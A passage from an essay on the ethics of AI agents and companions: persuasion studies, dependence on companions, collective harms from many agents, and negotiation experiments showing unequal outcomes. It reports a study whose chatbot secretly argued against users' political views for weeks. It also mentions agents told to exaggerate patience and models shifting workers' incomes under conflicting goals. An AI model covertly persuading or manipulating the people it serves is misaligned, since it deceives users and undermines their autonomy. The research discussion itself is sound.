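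Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

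Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, that would mean shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the difference is that 40% of the eight-week group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, it moved the others by about 0.057 (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The researchers measured that effect right after the conversation, so some of it would probably have faded.

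This makes Lazar's example of a billionaire's secretly partisan AI companions less worrying. But it is less reassuring about companions than about general assistants, because a companion can bring up politics unprompted with someone who has trusted it for years.

The experiment also shows that openness doesn't stop an agent from changing people. Lazar wants an attention guardian's paternalism to be transparent, but the open conversation was the one that changed minds. Openness matters because it lets people refuse the conversation or answer back. Someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument has often learned something, so we can't judge whether a change was legitimate by its size.

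### What is new in the "new ethics"?

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans accept that satisfying short-term preferences is not enough. They want relationships with agents to meet four norms. An agent should benefit its user. It should respect her autonomy, including by letting her control how intense the relationship becomes and by not encouraging excessive dependence. It should show appropriate care by attending to her needs over a long period. It should support her flourishing by adding to her human relationships without replacing them. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, had already warned that assistants could influence the goals people pursue.

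Doctors and nurses have long worked with values like these, and flourishing was Aristotle's central idea. The situation is less familiar because a third party, the developer, can change the agent at will, whereas a hospital cannot change a nurse's personality. In 2023 the company behind Replika changed its language model and blocked erotic role play, and one user compared the effect on their AI partner to a lobotomy. Gabriel and his co-authors therefore want developers to take on new responsibilities. Developers should be clear about how long a service will last, let users take their data elsewhere, and accept a duty of care to people who have become attached.

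The four norms don't settle whether to use the man's earlier or later ratings. Respect for his autonomy seems to favour letting him keep the companion he now wants, while the concern about dependence suggests that the companion should never have made him want it so much. Whether the companion benefits him depends on which ratings we use. The norms still improve on simple preference satisfaction because they cover more than his current wishes.

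### Vulnerability and care

The ethics of care, Kittay's tradition, starts from people's dependence on one another. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply it to AI systems that talk like people. They point out that the same sympathetic sentence may comfort one user, trap another and strengthen a third's delusion. Rules about which words a chatbot may use therefore miss much of the harm, which builds up over many conversations. Rules for fixed groups, such as the old, miss it too, because a healthy adult may become vulnerable after a divorce that isn't recorded on any form.

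They borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for cases where an attempt to help someone leaves him more exposed. It draws attention to something we miss if we only compare the man's preferences, which is that his rating of life without the companion has fallen from 7 to 4. He could manage well alone before, but now a bankruptcy, a price rise or a software update could lower his rating of his life by four points, and the company decides whether that happens. We can object to this even if his new preference is genuine.

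Someone who marries becomes vulnerable in the same way, and few people think that counts against marriage. Care ethicists can reply that a good spouse is vulnerable too, and has obligations that don't come with a subscription. Their approach gives a reason to regulate what companies owe to dependent users, but it doesn't show that depending on a companion is bad in itself. Xu and colleagues' proposal also has a drawback, because a system that monitors users for signs of vulnerability has to examine their most private conversations closely.

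### A simulated friend

The comparison with marriage raises Lazar's question of why a simulated friend should be worth less than a real one. He would likewise rather stand in front of Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks* than see any number of equally pleasing generated pictures.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine", from 1974, is the best-known argument for Lazar's side. Nozick imagined a machine that could give us any experiences we liked, including the experience of making friends, and thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. If so, we care about more than how life feels. A friend is also somebody who chose us, who could have left, and whose own life goes better because of us. If a companion has no mind, as Lazar believes, none of this can be true of it. That explains quite well why it isn't a friend, but not why conversations with it should have little value, since people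 also get a great deal from novels and diaries.

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the example by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. In one version, about half chose to stay. Real life may therefore appeal to us partly because we prefer whatever we are used to. As with the man's two ratings, the answer depends on which life a person is living when we ask.

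Using an AI companion can also affect whether people think it is a real friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who used relationship-seeking versions saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points out of 100. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious rose by 4.9 points, although the trial had given them no new evidence about consciousness. Mediation theorists such as Verbeek would expect something like this. Because use itself can lead people to see a companion as a friend, their calling it one is poor evidence that it is.

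A utilitarian can say of simulated friends, as of simulated sympathy, that only their effects on well-being count. But anyone who shares Lazar's conviction has only a sketch of what makes real things valuable and no way to weigh that value against a lonely person's relief.

### Taking the companion away

The longest of these trials lasted only eight weeks. A better one would last at least a year and include a group that used no companion. Beforehand, participants would rate life with a companion and life without one, and write down which changes in themselves they would welcome. The researchers would measure enjoyment, wanting and time with other people separately. At the end they would withdraw the companion for three months, with support for anyone who struggled, and tell participants exactly how its makers had tuned it. Then everyone would rate both lives again.

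If most users returned to roughly their original ratings, we would have good reason to treat the change as a temporary attachment and discount it. If they still preferred the companion after living without it and learning how it worked, and had also kept their friends, it would be hard to call their preference a product of manipulation. Either result would resolve much of the dispute without a new theory.

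The hard case would be a man who still gave ratings of 8 and 4 but saw far less of his friends, after writing at the start that he never wanted to become such a person. We could not settle by further measurement whether to trust his earlier view or his current one. That would support Lazar's claim that our theories are inadequate, but Parfit was already writing about this gap in 1984. The difference with AI is that companies could put millions of people in this position and could profit from one of the two answers.

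## How to judge effects that arise only from many agents together

The man with an AI companion could rate his own life before and after, but some effects of agents don't show up in any one user's life because they appear only when many people use agents. Everyone in a city may have an agent that is honest, loyal and good at bargaining, yet the rental market may suit all of them worse than it did before. The fourth question that divides the five views is whether theories built to judge single acts and relationships can judge the combined effects of millions of permissible delegations.

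### When both sides have an agent

Suppose a tenant and a landlord bargain over the rent. An AI agent costs £20 a month and gets its user terms worth £30 a month more if the other side has no agent. If both have one, neither gets better terms.

| | Landlord has no agent | Landlord has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant has no agent | 0 each | tenant −£30, landlord +£10 |
| Tenant has an agent | tenant +£10, landlord −£30 | −£20 each |

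The tenant is £10 better off with an agent whatever the landlord does, and the landlord is £10 better off with one whatever the tenant does. So both buy one, and each ends up £20 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result is easy to judge. A utilitarian would count the part of the £40 that is profit for the companies that sell the agents, but the tenant and the landlord would both prefer a world without the agents. A government could prevent the loss without deciding whether anybody had acted wrongly. With a tax of £15 per agent, a lone buyer would lose £5, so neither side would buy one and nobody would pay the tax.

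It is harder to say what the tenant should do if there is no tax. Going without an agent costs her £10 and saves the landlord £30, so a utilitarian would tell her to go without. Most people would say she needn't give up £10 to benefit her landlord, and an agent with a duty of loyalty to her would never suggest it.

Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If everyone successfully follows a theory that gives them all the same aim, as utilitarianism does, they can't together defeat that aim. Ordinary morality gives people different aims. Under it, parents should favour their own children, but if all parents do so, every child can end up worse off. Similarly, agents that each favour their own principal can leave every principal worse off. Parfit thought we should revise ordinary morality so that people do their part in such cases if enough others will. With only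 one tenant and one landlord, both must do their part, so a tenant can't use this rule to decide what to do if she doesn't know what her landlord will do.

### Harms too small to notice

In larger markets, one person's choice may make no visible difference. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for 1,000 flats. Each person used to apply for five, but each person's agent now applies for 50. Every landlord gets 50 applications instead of five and reads few of them carefully. The number of flats hasn't changed. If one applicant went back to five, 45 landlords would have 49 applications instead of 50.

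Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any victim to feel. Together, the torturers cause agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In his view, the people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This is hard to apply to the flats, because each reduction in applications would make things only slightly better and no particular group is the smallest that could have prevented the harm. The applicants also have a much better excuse than the torturers, because they need somewhere to live.

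The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that a consequentialist can judge each act by itself, without judging the set of acts it belongs to. Suppose every fiftieth application makes a landlord pay £100 for extra screening, and he passes that cost on to tenants. Each application then has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the cost, so its expected cost is £2, and the applicant can ask whether applying is worth that much. Julia Nefsky replied that some collective harms may have no threshold at which one more act makes a difference.

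In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz based responsibility on taking part. No single bomber crew made much difference to the firestorm that destroyed Dresden in 1945, but each meant to contribute to the raid, so Kutz held them accountable for what they did together. The flat-hunters have no such shared project, because each wants to beat the others. Kutz saw the same difficulty with pollution, for which he offered only a weaker kind of accountability, based on people's participation in a common way of life. His theory better fits a company that runs most of the agents, since the company designs the whole pattern and profits from it.

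### Sandy's search for a flat

Iris Marion Young's main example of structural injustice, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is a single mother called Sandy who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She spends her savings on a car so she can live further from her job. Then she finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Everyone she deals with behaves decently and follows the rules, yet she and her children may end up homeless.

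Young argued that this is unjust even though nobody has wronged Sandy. People who take part in the system share a responsibility to change it, mainly by acting together, even if they are not to blame for it. How much they should do depends on their power, their benefit from the system, their interest in change and their ability to organise. In a market full of agents, this responsibility falls first on the platforms and model makers, then on landlords, and also on tenants, because they have the most to gain from reform.

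We can therefore use her theory to judge an outcome that nobody intended. It doesn't specify how much a tenant with a good agent must do for people like Sandy, or what follows if the tenant does nothing. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that people who keep neglecting such a responsibility must eventually deserve blame.

AI agents could make part of this easier. Sandy's problem came from thousands of separate decisions, but if three companies' agents handled most applications in a city, each company could cut the limit from fifty flats to ten in a single update. A company that did so alone might lose customers to the other two, as in the bargaining example but with companies in place of tenants and landlords. An agreement between the companies or a regulation could solve that problem.

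### Could people bargain their way out?

Some economists hope agents will reduce such problems by making agreements cheap to reach. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could settle many conflicts themselves. The tenant and landlord above would together save £40 by agreeing to do without agents, so they should agree whenever reaching the agreement costs less than £40.

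Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, goes further and imagines a delivery truck's agent paying residents a "clean air fee" to use their street, or choosing another route if the fee is too high. The agents of 10,000 people near a factory could immediately form a coalition and name a price for accepting more pollution. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, would still have the state enforce contracts and forbid activities such as building bioweapons.

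Software may also make promises easier to keep. Computer scientists have shown that programs can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code, because each can make its cooperation depend on what it reads. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game whose equilibria can harm everyone and propose mediators that would change the designers' incentives.

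The objection is that bargaining can be efficient and still unfair. Suppose late-night music is worth £100 a month to a café, and quiet is worth £60 to the tenant upstairs. If the café has the right to play music, the tenant would offer at most £60 to stop it, and the café would refuse. If the tenant has a right to quiet, the café would pay her between £60 and £100 to give it up. The music continues either way, but the tenant is paid only in the second case. Wealth matters too, because a rich tenant might pay £150 for quiet while a poor one who needs sleep just as badly could not. The price they agree on between £60 and £100 may also depend on who has the better agent.

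Krier concedes much of this. He calls the initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice and leaves it to democratic politics. He also suggests public vouchers for agents, and using equal votes rather than payments to settle questions such as a neighbourhood's character. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a forum post in favour of large-scale bargaining, notes that Coase's theorem alone does not cover fair distribution. People who want to resolve collective harms by bargaining therefore still need a theory like Rawls's to decide what each party should start with.

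Making transactions easier can also cause collective harm. Shahidi and colleagues point out that help with writing applications can raise a job-seeker's chance of being hired, but when everyone can send tailored letters with almost no effort, employers get too many to choose well. One remedy they discuss is to make such actions cost something again. A £2 fee per application would match the expected cost in the flat example, but someone sending fifty applications would pay £100, which would deter poor applicants most.

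### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Vouchers would give everybody an agent, but not an equally good one. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and opportunity that come from unequal access to agents or from differences in what the agents can do. Several experiments have tried to measure how these differences affect prices.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate the prices of real products, including cars, electronics and property. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The researchers compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than it paid when bargaining with itself. When it was the buyer, weak sellers took in 7% to 14%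 less. On a rent of £1,000 a month, a 2% difference would cost a tenant £240 a year.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents trade their real belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

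The participants hardly noticed the inequality. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. People who can't tell that they are losing won't complain or switch to a better agent, so satisfaction surveys would not detect this inequality.

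A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between buyers and suppliers, using nine models from three companies. Capability helped models avoid losses: the weakest accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the others in at most 0.6%. But the company that made the model was a better predictor than capability of who got the larger share of the gains. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

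Instructions mattered even more, since most of the variation in shares came from how patient the agents were told their side was. Either firm can tell its agent to act more patient than the firm really is, so exaggerating patience becomes another move in the prisoner's dilemma.

Differences in people's skill at instructing agents may also create inequality. *Agentic Interactions* found that people differ considerably in their ability to get an agent to pursue their goals, and that their personal characteristics help predict this ability. In *Project Deal*, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after the researchers controlled for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

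### A market of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole markets instead of pairs. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a suitable restaurant or building contractor among 300 businesses, which also had agents. When the search returned the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. When it returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

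The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible for one busy customer, but if every agent does it, businesses gain more by answering quickly than by improving their food or lowering their prices. Nobody has to behave badly for this to happen, and a test of any one purchase might not reveal it.

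But collective effects can be good. In the randomised negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could let an AI delegate bargain for them. About half of the delegates' advantage went to people who weren't using a delegate, apparently because delegates improved the offers available to everyone.

That would reverse the bargaining example. Suppose an agent still costs £20 but, instead of taking £30 from the other side, finds £30 of new value that the two sides share equally. If only one side has an agent, that side loses £5 and the other gains £15. If both have agents and the benefits add up, each gains £10. But each side does better without an agent, whatever the other does, so neither buys one and each misses out on £10. The government should then subsidise agents, whereas in the first example it should tax them. We cannot learn from a moral theory which example real markets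 resemble.

### Two models of slower effects

Other collective effects may take years to appear. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) describe a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others will cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. Anyone can choose a "moral" AI, which cannot cheat, and the other side can see that choice.

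In their numerical example, two people who cooperate get 3 each, and two who cheat get 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose 40% of people are willing to cooperate. Without moral AI, they trust each other too little to do so, and everybody gets 1. When moral AI becomes available, the model implies that 70% of the willing cooperators adopt it. Willing cooperators then average about 1.3 and selfish people about 2.1, because selfish people can exploit anyone whose agent can't cheat.

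Both groups gain at first, so an early evaluation would count moral AI as a success. But Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher payoffs spread. The share of willing cooperators therefore shrinks towards one in six, at which point nobody wants moral AI and everyone's payoff is back to 1. Without moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%.

If people can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a moral AI, everyone may end up using one and cooperation may last, but other possible outcomes still favour the selfish. The argument also depends on values spreading according to the material success they bring, and parents, schools and religions often teach children values that don't bring it. The argument is still useful because it shows how a technology that improves conduct could weaken the motives behind it.

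The second model is about measurement. Economists who design income taxes usually assume that people choose their own working hours, so that their earnings reveal something about their welfare. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) consider the case where an agent chooses the hours by a rule the government can't see. Suppose two drivers earn the same, and each takes home £12 for her last hour. One driver's agent has overworked her, and she would value that hour at £16 as free time. The other would value it at £8. A tax change that leads both agents to cut an hour makes the first driver £4 better off and the second £4 worse off, but their tax records look identical.

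In 4,500 test runs, five AI systems nearly always picked the best option for the worker when they had no other goal. When the researchers gave them conflicting goals, Claude mostly still did, while others shifted workers' incomes up or down. A government would need to audit the agents as well as collect income figures. The model also assumes each worker's true preferences are fixed, so it is harder to use if agents change what people want.

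### Varying how many people have agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations and games. The agents that Zhu and colleagues and Liang and Xu studied bargained only with other software, and the restaurants in *Magentic Marketplace* are simulated. In *Project Deal*, employees did exchange goods, but only those from a market in which everyone had Opus, so the differences between strong and weak agents come from deals that nobody carried out. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, but that doesn't show who gains.

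Comparing people who have agents with people who don't can mislead, even though it is the obvious way to study a real market. The bargaining example shows why. The table gives the average result per person if tenants and landlords adopt agents at the same rate and meet at random.

| Share with agents | With an agent | Without an agent | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +£2.50 | −£7.50 | −£5 |
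| 50% | −£5 | −£15 | −£10 |
| 75% | −£12.50 | −£22.50 | −£15 |

At every stage, users are £10 better off than non-users, so a researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that agents help, even though the average person keeps getting worse off.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by giving agents to a larger share of people in some markets than in others. In a trial published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young job-seekers who were offered help in different areas of France, and found that those who got it did better partly at the expense of those who didn't. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar experiments that vary the proportion of AI in a group, along with models calibrated with field data.

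A city could vary the share of flat-hunters it offers free letting agents, with none in some districts and a quarter, half or all in others. If people without agents did worse as the share rose, the agents would be taking from them, as in the bargaining example. If they did better, the agents would be creating value for others, as in *Choose Your Agent*. The city could also give some people stronger agents than others to see whether the gaps in the simulations appear in real rents. The trial would need to last for years to test a prediction like Ao and Wu's about values.

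If everyone lost, as in the first example, the city could tax or limit agents before philosophers agreed on what each tenant should have done. If some people gained and others lost, it would face the same dispute about distribution as with the 100 flat-hunters. The trial might also show that rents and waiting times had improved but that tenants and landlords no longer met before signing a lease. If each of them were glad to avoid the meeting, nothing would be wrong under a theory based only on individual complaints. Anyone who thought the city had lost something would have to explain why contact between strangers matters beyond its benefits to each of them.
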